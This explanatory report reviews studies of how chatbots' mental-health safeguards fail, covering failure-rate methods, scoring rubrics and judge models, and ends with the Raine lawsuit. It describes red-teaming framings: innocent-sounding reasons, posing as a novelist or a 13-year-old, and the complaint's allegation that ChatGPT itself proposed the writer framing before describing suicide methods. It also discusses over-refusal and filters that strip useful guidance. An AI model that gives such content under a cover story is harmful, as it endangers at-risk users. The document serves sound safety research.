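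Another test in the same study suggests that changing the stated purpose can still matter. It used 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online harm. Ten were about suicide and self-harm, ten about eating disorders, and ten about substance use. The researchers gave the models each prompt 100 times, with and without a brief, innocent-sounding reason for asking. In the methods section they describe giving the reason after the first reply, but in a note to the results they describe attaching it to the original prompt. GPT-4o again judged the replies, this time using a broader definition of harm that included presenting the behaviour as normal.

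On suicide and self-harm, changing the stated purpose raised the share of harmful replies from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1 and from 0.4% to 10% for Ash, but lowered it from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. Most models did worse on eating disorders, where the share rose from 58% to 83% for GPT-5.1 and from 38.1% to 90.7% for Kimi K2.

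## Direct and subtle prompts compared across sixteen conditions

In a June 2026 preprint, *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, Schoene, Canca and colleagues extended the 2025 tests from two topics to 16. They report that chatbots' safeguards against dangerous answers worked reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For some other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates reached 100%.

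### Conditions, prompts and scoring

The researchers took the conditions from DSM-5, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Besides the five already mentioned, Northeastern University names prenatal and postpartum depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress, insomnia and gambling. DSM-5 treats postpartum depression as a form of major depression that begins during pregnancy or within four weeks of the birth, rather than as a separate diagnosis. The researchers seem to have tested it separately, so the 100% figure for major depression may not apply to it.

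The researchers used four kinds of prompt, which they call adversarial attack variants (an adversarial attack is an input designed to make a system fail). Some prompts were direct, such as those about an intent to use drugs or restrict eating, and others were subtle. It's unclear from the study's published summaries how the four variants divide between direct and subtle.

Schoene and colleagues also drew up a taxonomy of harm with eight dimensions. This improves on Schoene and Canca's 2025 work, which had no rigorous framework for deciding what counted as a failure. Scoring on several dimensions can distinguish a reply that mentions a dangerous practice in general terms from one that adapts it to a particular person. But the summaries don't name the eight dimensions, and the headline rates don't show how serious a typical failure was.

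The university says only that there were "hundreds" of conversations. With 16 conditions and four variants, one conversation per combination would total 384 for six models or 512 for eight. If the researchers ran about one conversation per combination, each model's result for each condition rests on roughly four conversations.

If each model had only about four conversations per condition, a failure rate of 100% could be luck. A chatbot that fails half the time will fail four times out of four in one case out of 16. At that rate, about five of the 84 pairings of the six models with the 14 conditions other than suicide and self-harm would show 100% by luck alone. A 100% rate for a condition across all six models would be much stronger evidence, because it would be based on about 24 conversations. Luck is also unlikely to explain the general pattern, because some systems had high overall rates.

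### Protection for two topics

The university reports that, on topics other than suicide and self-harm, the researchers obtained detailed information about doses of illegal drugs, ways to avoid eating, and ways to hide postpartum depression from a doctor. The university does not make clear whether all eight chatbots gave all of this information or whether the list combines the worst answers from different chatbots.

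The strength of the safeguards didn't match the danger. Canca told the university that some models were much more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which she considers obviously more dangerous. Patchy refusal training is a more plausible explanation than a deliberate ranking by risk, which would have produced the opposite result, but nobody outside the companies can check what the training covered.

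Company policies are uneven too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have clear policies on suicide and self-harm, but these don't explicitly cover many of the other conditions. Public pressure has also centred on suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had advised him on methods and discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called the death tragic but denied responsibility, and several more lawsuits followed.

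Schoene argues that companies could build the same protections for substance use, eating disorders or anything else, and asks why they haven't. One difficulty is deciding what to withhold. Very few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot for a method of suicide, but someone with bipolar disorder may need to know about the dose of her medicine, and a father may need to know how his daughter could be hiding an eating disorder. Schoene and colleagues want developers to define categories of harm for each condition before building safeguards to fit them. A company that hasn't done this may not count some of the replies behind these failure rates as failures.

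Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, had found the same unevenness seven months earlier. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covers its tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers saw improvements in how the chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but judged them unsafe for the full range of conditions that affect young people. The unevenness is therefore unlikely to come only from how the Northeastern researchers wrote their prompts.

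OpenAI's own efforts have gone somewhat beyond suicide. According to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, the company says its newer safeguards reduced undesired replies on psychosis, mania, self-harm and emotional dependence by 65–80%. Mania is a central feature of bipolar disorder, one of the conditions on which Canca found some models forthcoming. Both findings could hold for the same chatbot, because it may respond carefully to a user who seems manic but withhold nothing from a user who asks about bipolar disorder and shows no sign of it.

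### The effect of hiding intent

Hiding the user's intent made safeguards more likely to fail "across the board", according to Northeastern University. Neither the university nor the preprint's abstract gives a figure for the difference.

The overall failure rates do suggest a limit for some systems. The university reports a rate of 81% for the most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in the study. Suppose that this is a share of conversations, that each condition had the same number of them, and that these three systems never failed on suicide or self-harm. Those two topics would make up an eighth of the tests, so the systems must have failed in about 93% of the others:

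81 ÷ 87.5 ≈ 0.93

If half of the remaining conversations were direct, those must have worked at least about 85% of the time, even if every subtle prompt worked. Hiding the intent could then have added at most about 15 percentage points. If only one variant in four was direct, the direct rate could have been as low as 70%, and the difference as large as 30 points.

On these assumptions, the three systems usually answered users who openly said they meant to do something harmful, so a cover story was seldom needed. Hiding the intent could have made a bigger difference with chatbots that refused more often. But the calculation doesn't hold if the 81% measures something else, such as the share of conditions on which a chatbot failed at least once (13 out of 16 is also 81%).

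In the test by Stamatis and colleagues, giving an innocent-sounding reason for the request raised GPT-5.1's share of harmful replies about eating disorders by 25 percentage points. Their prompts and scoring were different, so this figure can't replace the missing one, but it suggests that a cover story can raise the failure rate considerably even when a model already fails more than half the time.

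A fair comparison also requires the direct and subtle prompts to ask for the same information. A novelist's request for a scene may be longer than a patient's question and invite more detail, and either difference could change the answer regardless of the hidden intent. The researchers could separate these effects by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in their stated purpose.

Chatbots also have trouble recognizing hidden risk when the user isn't trying to deceive them. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which evaluated replies to people in a mental health crisis, found systemic weaknesses in how models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of danger. A model that misses the risk in a sincere but indirect message will probably also miss it in a message written to look like research for a book.

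### The supposed novelist

In the postpartum depression case, the researchers posed as a young adult novelist. According to the university, they only had to tell DeepSeek that a character wanted to hide her symptoms for it to explain how.

In the part of the reply that the university published, DeepSeek wrote about the mother as a character in the story. It also gave her a line to say and explained its purpose and what she would leave out. A real mother could repeat the line word for word to a relative or a health visitor.

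The same passage also describes the fear behind the character's calm manner, which a novelist could legitimately want. DeepSeek could have kept the fear and left the deception vague without much loss to the scene.

This failure is less serious than telling someone a drug dose. Many women already hide their symptoms, and a mother could probably think of a similar line herself, but a ready-made answer saves her the effort. The university published only a short extract, so the rest of the reply may have gone further.

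It is also unclear how much the novel contributed. The university attributes the answer to the fictional explanation but does not report what DeepSeek said when the researchers asked about concealment directly. A system that failed in 81% of tests might also have answered the direct question. The case is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can give usable advice within a story, but weaker evidence that it would have refused without the story.

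In another test, the researchers told the model that they had an underage girl and wanted to know how she should take substances. Schoene said that the model "went off writing a whole novel about it", by which she seems to mean a very long answer, and that its ideas became more personalised. The researchers had said openly that the drugs were for a minor, which is a reason for caution under any policy. Schoene and colleagues are particularly concerned about the growing use of these models in education, where many users are minors.

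### Differences between the systems

Claude was the safest system across the conditions and refused most often, according to Schoene. Grok, xAI's chatbot, performed as well as Claude Sonnet. The university gives no failure rate for either, so it is unclear how far ahead of the 81% group they were. Even the best performers were inconsistent from one condition to another.

Two older versions, ChatGPT 4.0 (presumably GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash, most consistently gave highly specific sensitive information. This finding is about how detailed their answers were, so they didn't necessarily fail in more than 81% of tests. Both have since been replaced. The university calls the newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek the most recent but doesn't give their version numbers, so it is hard to tell which releases the 81% figure applies to.

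Schoene and colleagues refer to six proprietary models in their abstract, while the university's article about the study refers to eight chatbots. The article identifies seven: Claude Sonnet, Grok, DeepSeek, and an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT and Gemini. The eighth might be a second Claude model, since the university calls Sonnet the flagship. The researchers may also have tested more systems after the preprint, because the article seems to date from about August 2026. Neither account explains the difference, and the 100% rates in the abstract may not cover the same systems as the 81% rates in the article.

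Rankings may also depend on the kind of test. *Between Help and Harm* evaluated how models respond to someone in crisis, and found that an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) failed more often than the commercial ones. The Northeastern researchers instead tried to extract information, and DeepSeek, whose developer also releases open-weight models, failed no more often than ChatGPT or Gemini. A chatbot may support a distressed user well but still miss a false reason for asking, so neither ranking should guide the choice of a chatbot for every purpose.

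### Jailbreak tests in TrustMH-Bench

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based its jailbreak tests on the professional rules of mental health care. It evaluated 12 models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including reliability, privacy and safety, and counted jailbreak resistance as part of safety. Six of the models were general, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The other six were specialised, such as MentalLLaMA and PsycoLLM.

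The researchers combined nine international guidelines, including the American Counseling Association's code of ethics and World Health Organization guidance on AI in health, into 14 principles. From these they built a set of harmful requests covering different kinds of violation, then rewrote the requests using 13 types of attack. Some attacks dictate how the model should begin its reply, some restrict its style, and some mix the harmful request with other tasks.

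The refusal rate is the share of replies that a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, labeled as refusals. A second classifier scored the replies to successful jailbreaks from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Xiong and colleagues define as offensive, derogatory or psychologically harmful content.

Across the whole benchmark, the specialised models did fairly well in conversation but were markedly weak in situations that involved risk or required them to respect boundaries. Training a model on psychology evidently doesn't guarantee that it will refuse when it should. Among the general models, Xiong and colleagues single out weaknesses in ethics, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and the robustness of generated text. They don't list jailbreak resistance, which may mean that the general models did comparatively well at it. None of the 12 models did well on every aspect.

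A model could resist these attacks and still behave as the Northeastern study found. It can learn to treat a message as suspect when the message dictates how the reply begins or hides one task among several. The novelist's message does neither, so the model has to judge whether her purpose is believable and whether the answer would be harmful even if it is. Xiong and colleagues also based their definition of harm on what a professional must not do, while Schoene and colleagues based theirs on what could hurt a person with a given condition.

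TrustMH-Bench's scoring would also work poorly for the novelist's request. If a chatbot described her character's fear but declined to write the deception, a classifier that looks only for refusals could count the reply as a successful jailbreak, even though it may be the best answer. If the chatbot wrote the deception in full, the toxicity classifier would probably give the reply a low score because it would be polite and sympathetic, without offensive language.

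## How testers decide that a safeguard has failed

A failure rate is the number of failed tests divided by the number of tests. To calculate it, testers have to choose how bad a reply must be to count as a failure, and whether one test is a single reply, a whole conversation or a medical condition. Two careful teams that choose differently could publish very different rates from the same transcripts.

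### What counts as one test

Imagine that a team tests a chatbot on 16 conditions, with four conversations about each and five replies per conversation. The team finds 13 dangerous replies, each about a different condition. The chatbot has then failed in:

- 13 of 320 replies, or 4%
- 13 of 64 conversations, or 20%
- 13 of 16 conditions, or 81%

All three rates are correct. The rate per reply can make a chatbot seem safer than it is, especially in long conversations where most replies concern nothing risky. The rate per condition shows how widely a weakness extends, but a condition on which the chatbot failed once counts the same as one on which it always fails. The share of conversations with a failure is probably closest to a user's own risk.

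Even that share leaves out the fact that people can try again. If a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations, and each new conversation is independent of the last, the chance that at least one of four attempts works is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Testers who mark a condition as failed when any attempt succeeds will therefore report a higher rate the more attempts they make.

Some teams count failures on individual safety criteria rather than failed conversations. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and imaginary teenagers, and checked each one against whichever of 22 safety criteria applied. The chatbots failed 43.3% of these checks, or 24.9% when hidden instructions gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. Neither figure is the share of conversations that went wrong. A conversation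 that met nine of ten criteria would add only one failure in ten checks, even if the chatbot's one failure was to miss a sign of suicide risk.

The averages also don't show which checks improved. With the extra instructions, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A chatbot can fail by leaving something out. A reply to the novelist could give no advice on hiding an illness and still miss clear signs that she was describing herself.

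### How bad a reply has to be

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, scored the same replies under a broad rule and a narrow one. Their benchmark, MedHarm, contains 1,100 dangerous medical requests in ten categories, such as deliberate overdose and covert poisoning. Under the broad rule, a reply fails if it contains any unsafe medical content, even if the content is partial or hedged. Under the narrow rule, it fails only if it gives concrete, step-by-step guidance that somebody could use to cause harm. These are the results for four of the 15 models:

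| Model | Any unsafe content | Actionable guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

The narrow rule removes 19% to 28% of each model's failures and doesn't change how the four models rank. The reduction would probably be larger for questions about hiding postpartum depression. Most MedHarm requests are for something like a dangerous procedure, so an unsafe answer tends to include steps. But a reply to the novelist can discuss concealment at length, including shame and the fear of losing the baby, without giving a patient anything to use. The disputed Claude result in the 2025 Northeastern study also depended on the choice of rule.

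Neither rule measures severity. Under the narrow rule, clear instructions for something mildly harmful would count as a failure, while a vague hint about something lethal might pass. A scale with several dimensions, such as the eight that Schoene and colleagues use, can record both how clear a response is and how severe the harm could be.

MedHarm's requests have three levels of disguise. Some are openly harmful, some are placed inside role-play or fiction, and about 40% are worded as professional inquiries. Li, Sun and colleagues report results by category of harm, not by level of disguise, so the benchmark can't yet show whether fictional framing works better than asking openly.

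Any single rule may be too blunt to apply to every request. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt in their benchmark, DiagSafe, its own scoring rubric. Each rubric lists four or five harms that a reply to that prompt might cause, along with exemptions such as objective discussion or common legal knowledge. A reply is unsafe if it causes any listed harm and no exemption applies. The judge scores its usefulness separately, from 0 to 3.

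A single prompt about a recreational drug, given to seven models, illustrates the method. Three models passed. One declined and offered a harmless alternative, one described the effects but stressed the damage, and one simply refused. Four failed. The worst explained how to make and obtain the drug, while the mildest only made it sound pleasant without enough warning. A safe-or-unsafe label would not have recorded most of these differences.

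For the novelist's request, testers using a rubric might fail a reply that supplies wording for misleading a clinician, but not one that explains why mothers stay silent. They could separately score whether the reply would help a writer. To write the rubric, testers would have to decide in advance where to draw the line that Schoene and Canca drew case by case in 2025.

Rubrics also seem to make automated scoring more accurate. Li, Huang and colleagues compared judge models with human labels on 236 replies. Their best judge, Hy3, matched the human labels 87.29% of the time with a general safety instruction and 95.34% with the rubrics, a gain of 19 replies. Hy3 had also written the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, but two other judges also improved, by about nine and five percentage points. Li, Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the choice of scorer had a much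 larger effect, with a change of automated scorer moving the measured success of attacks by nearly 30 points.

### How far chance can move a rate

Even with a fixed unit and a clear rule, a small test gives an imprecise rate. If a chatbot fails 13 tests out of 16, its observed failure rate is 81%. The Wilson interval estimates which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

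Here p is the observed rate (0.8125), n is the number of tests (16), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.752 ± 0.182, or about 57% to 93%. The 13 failures in 16 tests could plausibly come from a chatbot that fails slightly more than half the time or from one that nearly always fails. The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit above 100%, which is why statisticians prefer Wilson's formula for small samples.

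Northeastern University reports an 81% failure rate for three chatbots but doesn't give the number of tests. The rate could be 13 of 16 or 52 of 64, which would have a narrower 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 89%. The three identical rates weakly suggest that the number of tests was small. Ties are fairly common with 16 tests per chatbot, because the possible rates are about six points apart, but a three-way tie would be more of a coincidence with several hundred.

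A chatbot can pass every test and still have a safeguard that sometimes fails. One that fails in 3% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Stamatis and colleagues argue that many of the field's test sets are small and that testers run them too few times to catch rare failures. A rare failure could still affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

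This kind of interval accounts only for random variation. It assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conversations of interest, but researchers usually choose prompts they expect to expose a weakness. Adding more hand-picked prompts would narrow the interval but would not make the rate any more typical of ordinary use.

### Clinicians, researchers and judge models

Clinicians can rate the question as well as the reply. In a 2025 test, McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. Across the 9,000 replies, no chatbot directly answered any question in the highest risk group, but the chatbots did not reliably tell the intermediate risk levels apart.

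This design can show when a chatbot is too cautious as well as too open, because avoiding a low-risk question also departs from the clinicians' ratings. But it doesn't measure harm, since a direct answer can be responsible and an indirect one can still contain something dangerous. The 100 repeats show how consistently a chatbot treats each question, but they don't make up for having only 30 questions, all written by the same team.

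Clinicians who score the replies may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists completed a 90-minute training session and then rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, including potential harm, empathy and boundaries. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

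The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, because she wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy. Of the 170 replies to which the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2, so averaging their scores would give those 163 replies a 3, a score neither of them gave.

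Experts disagreed about replies on suicide and self-harm more than about most others, though their scores varied slightly more for replies involving hallucinations. They disagreed relatively little about replies on eating disorders. This is a problem for testers because the topics with the strongest chatbot safeguards are also among those where experts disagree most about what makes a good reply.

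The low intraclass correlations may overstate the problem, because the measure falls when replies are similar in quality, and these replies came from four fairly capable models. The meaning of the harm scores is also unclear. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every quality, but in the results a high harm score means more harm. The strictest psychiatrist's harm scores averaged above 4.7, so we can't tell whether she considered the replies close to harmless or very dangerous.

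Narrower questions produce better agreement. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, worked with clinicians to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Two people applied them to 64 replies, making 448 judgments each. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

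κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most replies are safe. Two raters who each mark 90% of replies as safe at random will agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. The two raters in the psychosis study reached 0.80. They then resolved their disagreements to produce a single set of labels, and the researchers compared three judge models against those labels. Gemini scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

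The judges did best on the most concrete question, whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, where Gemini matched the human labels perfectly. On whether a reply embellished a delusion, the majority vote scored only 0.34. Judging whether a scene contains usable advice for hiding an illness seems closer to the delusion question. The two human raters also had no clinical training, so the study shows that a model can apply written criteria much as careful non-specialists do, but not that the criteria are right. For example, they count any practical suggestion other than a referral as a fault, which some clinicians would object to.

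Clinicians can agree too when the task is well defined. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an evaluation called VERA-MH, in which reliability was 0.77 among licensed clinicians and 0.81 between a judge model and the clinicians' consensus. These figures may not be directly comparable with the psychiatrists' intraclass correlations, but the contrast suggests that agreement depends heavily on what the raters have to decide. Clinicians are needed most to write the criteria and settle hard cases. A judge model can then do most of the rating, as long as people keep checking samples of its ratings.

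A judge model that usually agrees with people can still be too inaccurate to measure small differences between models. In MedHarm, the judge agreed with human labels on 91% of a 200-request sample for unsafe content and 88% for actionable guidance. Its 9% error rate for unsafe content was more than twice GPT-5.5's unsafe rate of 4.1%. The errors may be concentrated in borderline replies, which a cautious model produces less often, but a gap of one or two percentage points between models could easily come from mistakes by the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues call the judge GPT-5 in their main text but GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, in the appendix.

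### Separating the story from the request

No study described so far reports how chatbots answered the same health question asked plainly and asked for a novel. A test could put each of a set of risky questions both ways, requesting the same information each time. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses similar pairs to study delusions. In one published pair, a small open model offered support to an imaginary school principal who was having suicidal thoughts, but endorsed his harmful plan when he described a comparable crisis in terms of a religious delusion. A single pair can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that such comparisons can detect differences in how a model responds to the two framings.

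A story also makes a message longer and gives the chatbot information about the user. In Yildirim's experiment, a bland paragraph about the user's job and hobbies changed how often models refused. The test therefore needs a third version of each question, about as long as the story version but with irrelevant personal details in place of the novel. If the safeguard fails equally often on the story version and the third version, the novel itself isn't causing the failures.

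Testers should send each message in a new conversation with memory switched off, in random order and to the same version of the chatbot. The results are easiest to read in pairs, each made up of the story version and the plain version of one request. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the safeguard fails on both versions in 60, on neither in 20, on only the story version in 17, and on only the plain version in 3. The failure rates are 77% with the story and 63% without, and the whole difference comes from the 20 pairs with different results. If the story had no effect, those 20 pairs would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 3 about 0.3% of the time.

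Detecting a smaller effect takes more tests. If a safeguard failed on 50% of plain requests and 65% of those framed as fiction, a team without matched pairs would need about 170 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Matching can reduce that number. Testing many different questions is more informative than repeating a few, though each needs some repeats because the same message can get different replies.

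The scorers should not know which chatbot wrote a reply or which version of the question it answered. Hiding the version is difficult because a reply to a novelist will usually mention the character. Someone who isn't scoring could replace the character's name with "the person" and remove the narration, so that the scorers see only the advice. The scorers should score the original afterwards too, since narration can make advice too vague to use.

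This design covers a user who mentions the novel from the start. A user who mentions it only after a refusal needs a different comparison, which could follow the method of Mock and colleagues. Whenever a chatbot set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. In one the teenager accepted the limit, in another she asked again in a different way, and in a third she applied emotional pressure. Without the extra safety instructions, pressure raised failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10–12 percentage points. Since persistence alone can have an effect, a test of fictional framing would need one copy where the user brings up a novel and another where she only repeats the question. The results would apply only to chatbots that refuse at some point.

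Testers also have to decide whether the imaginary user should follow a script. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) gave every model the same prewritten messages, so differences in the replies couldn't come from what the user said. Mock and colleagues had a language model play the teenager and respond to each chatbot, which is more realistic but introduces differences between conversations. For a first test of the novelist's claim, a script seems better because the aim is to change one thing at a time.

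### Counting refusals as well as failures

The same test should include harmless requests from writers, such as how postpartum depression feels or how a doctor would treat it. Without them, a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The figures in this table are invented:

| Chatbot | Risky requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
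| B | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| C | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A has the lowest failure rate and C the highest. But A is useless to a writer, and the choice between B and C depends on how common risky requests are. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are risky, B gives 5 unsafe replies and refuses 570 harmless requests, while C gives 10 unsafe replies and refuses 95. B therefore refuses 475 more harmless requests to avoid 5 unsafe replies, or 95 for each unsafe reply avoided. That might be justified if the unsafe replies contained lethal doses, but it would be hard to defend if they contained only a line of dialogue that a mother could have thought of herself.

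In DiagSafe, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low unsafe rates, but most of its usefulness scores were below 1.5 out of 3, partly because it often refused without offering anything else.

Refusals of risky requests also differ in quality. Li, Sun and colleagues scored how well each reply avoided harmful detail while still giving sound guidance, such as a general safety principle or advice to see a doctor. When they put a filter in front of one Llama model, its rate of unsafe replies fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but its score for safe guidance fell from 96.2% to 1.3%. The model had already been declining nearly all of these requests while giving useful guidance. The filter replaced these replies with a bare rejection, removing guidance that may be the most valuable part of the reply for someone who is ill.

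### What a reply adds to what is already available

None of these scoring rules accounts for what a user could find without a chatbot. A sentence copied from a hospital website would count as actionable guidance in MedHarm if it gave usable steps. A failure rate based on these rules is a reasonable measure of whether the chatbot follows its developer's rules, but it overstates how much harm the chatbot adds.

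Testers could measure how much a chatbot's answer adds by comparing it with what a researcher can find without one. The researcher would spend ten minutes with a search engine, and perhaps a few published novels and memoirs about postpartum depression, and write down the most useful answer she found. Scorers would then rate her answer and the chatbot's without knowing which was which. If they found the two equally usable, the chatbot would mainly save time.

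A chatbot could add more than that, because it can tailor its answer to one person, as Schoene and Canca pointed out, and answer follow-up questions. A novel may contain a convincing scene in which a mother deceives her health visitor, but the character's circumstances differ from the reader's, and the reader can't ask for another version. A reader who searches may also come across material that encourages her to get help, which a reply written as a scene may not include.

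The comparison would probably matter more for some harms than for others. If the chatbot's line of dialogue is no more usable than a line from a library book, a tester could reasonably treat it as a minor failure. For suicide methods, however, getting the same information faster may itself be dangerous, because crises are often short. The baseline is also becoming harder to define because search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results. A tester who wants a comparison without a chatbot would have to ignore the summary and read only the linked pages.

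## Whether people at risk use fictional framing outside tests

Ryan McBain led the RAND study that put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots. In August 2025, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by The Standard that he didn't think the kind of trickery behind some shocking replies in another group's test was likely in most real-world interactions. The story paraphrased him, and "trickery" is the news agency's word. He was more concerned that chatbots should give good information to users who show signs of suicidal thinking.

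McBain was talking about researchers who had posed as teenagers and given false reasons for asking, but his objection applies equally to someone who claims to be writing a novel. His claim is about most conversations, so a few real cases can't refute it. Even if he is right, the problem could still be serious if the few people who use such framings are among those in most danger.

McBain's own study partly supports his view. ChatGPT consistently answered some slightly indirect high-risk questions that he thought it should have treated as red flags. Someone who asks indirectly may therefore get an answer without a cover story. But the study used single questions, so it couldn't show what people do after a refusal, when they have the most reason to claim they are writing a novel.

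### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

The replies that McBain was discussing came from a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group whose prompts Stamatis and colleagues later reused. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes how the group's researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drink, drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. They then repeated the questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. Associated Press reporters reviewed over three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then detailed, personalised plans.

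When ChatGPT refused, the researchers got the information by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. The later Associated Press story mentions a presentation or school project. These excuses are closer to academic framing than to fiction. A 13-year-old often has a presentation to prepare, so the word "trickery" may make the method sound more elaborate than it was.

The figure for dangerous replies doesn't show how often these excuses worked, because neither news story separates replies that followed an excuse from replies to plain requests. ChatGPT wrote suicide letters for one of the invented teenagers with little prompting. The researchers sometimes let ChatGPT steer the conversation, and nearly half the time it volunteered further information. The group classified the replies itself and published the results without peer review. The test also predates the protections for teenagers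 that OpenAI was strengthening that September.

The main limit in relation to McBain's objection is that the researchers chose the excuses themselves. They showed that a child could get past a refusal with a very ordinary lie, but they had no evidence about how many children try.

### The Raine case

McBain's study came out on 26 August 2025, the day that Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their case includes an alleged use of fictional framing by a teenager who was in real danger. (In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988, and many other countries have similar lines.)

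Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the family, sets out the allegations most fully in its *First Amended Complaint*. The complaint says that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by December. In March 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT answered a question about suicide methods and offered more help if he was asking as a writer, adding that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. It initially resisted a more specific question and gave him crisis resources, but answered after he said that he was creating a character. The complaint says that he attempted suicide soon afterwards.

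If this account is accurate, Adam did present a request as fiction, after ChatGPT raised the idea. The family's lawyers argue that the chatbot taught him how to get around its safeguards. A milder reading is that its reply was a clumsy attempt to find out why he was asking, which named a purpose that would get him more help. Either way, he didn't have to think of the excuse himself, which weakens the assumption that only a determined or skilful user would find it.

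The excuse was also unconvincing, because Adam had already spoken about his own suicidal thoughts and told ChatGPT that he had prepared to act on them. According to the complaint, the product's memory recorded his age as 16, and over the months OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The conversation therefore resembles Schoene and Canca's 2025 scripts, except that the excuse was a fictional character instead of an academic purpose.

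Fictional framing is only a small part of what the family alleges. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was discussing methods by January 2025. Adam speaks openly as himself in most of the exchanges the complaint quotes, and in their last conversation, ChatGPT allegedly told him that he didn't need to soften what he was asking. A safeguard that ignored every claim that a question was about a character would not have stopped most of these replies.

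The lawyers also blame changes to OpenAI's rules. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced refusal with an instruction to keep talking to users about suicide and self-harm, and that in February 2025 it removed both topics from its list of disallowed content. *Amended Complaint* (2025), a news alert about the filing, says these allegations change the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. If the lawyers are right about the rules, the changes may also have made it easier to get past safeguards by stating a purpose, such as writing fiction, because a chatbot told to take care rather than refuse the whole topic has to judge the context.

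OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that, according to the company, he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings and broke the terms of use. The family disputes this account.

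Both sides therefore say that Adam hid his purpose at least once. OpenAI's claim supports its argument that he misused the product, so it is not an admission of fault. Their agreement also doesn't show how often he used fiction, since people can disguise their intentions in other ways. OpenAI could be right that he hid his purpose repeatedly, because the complaint quotes only a small part of what it describes as thousands of chats.

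The chat records could settle this question. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. An update that December says that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

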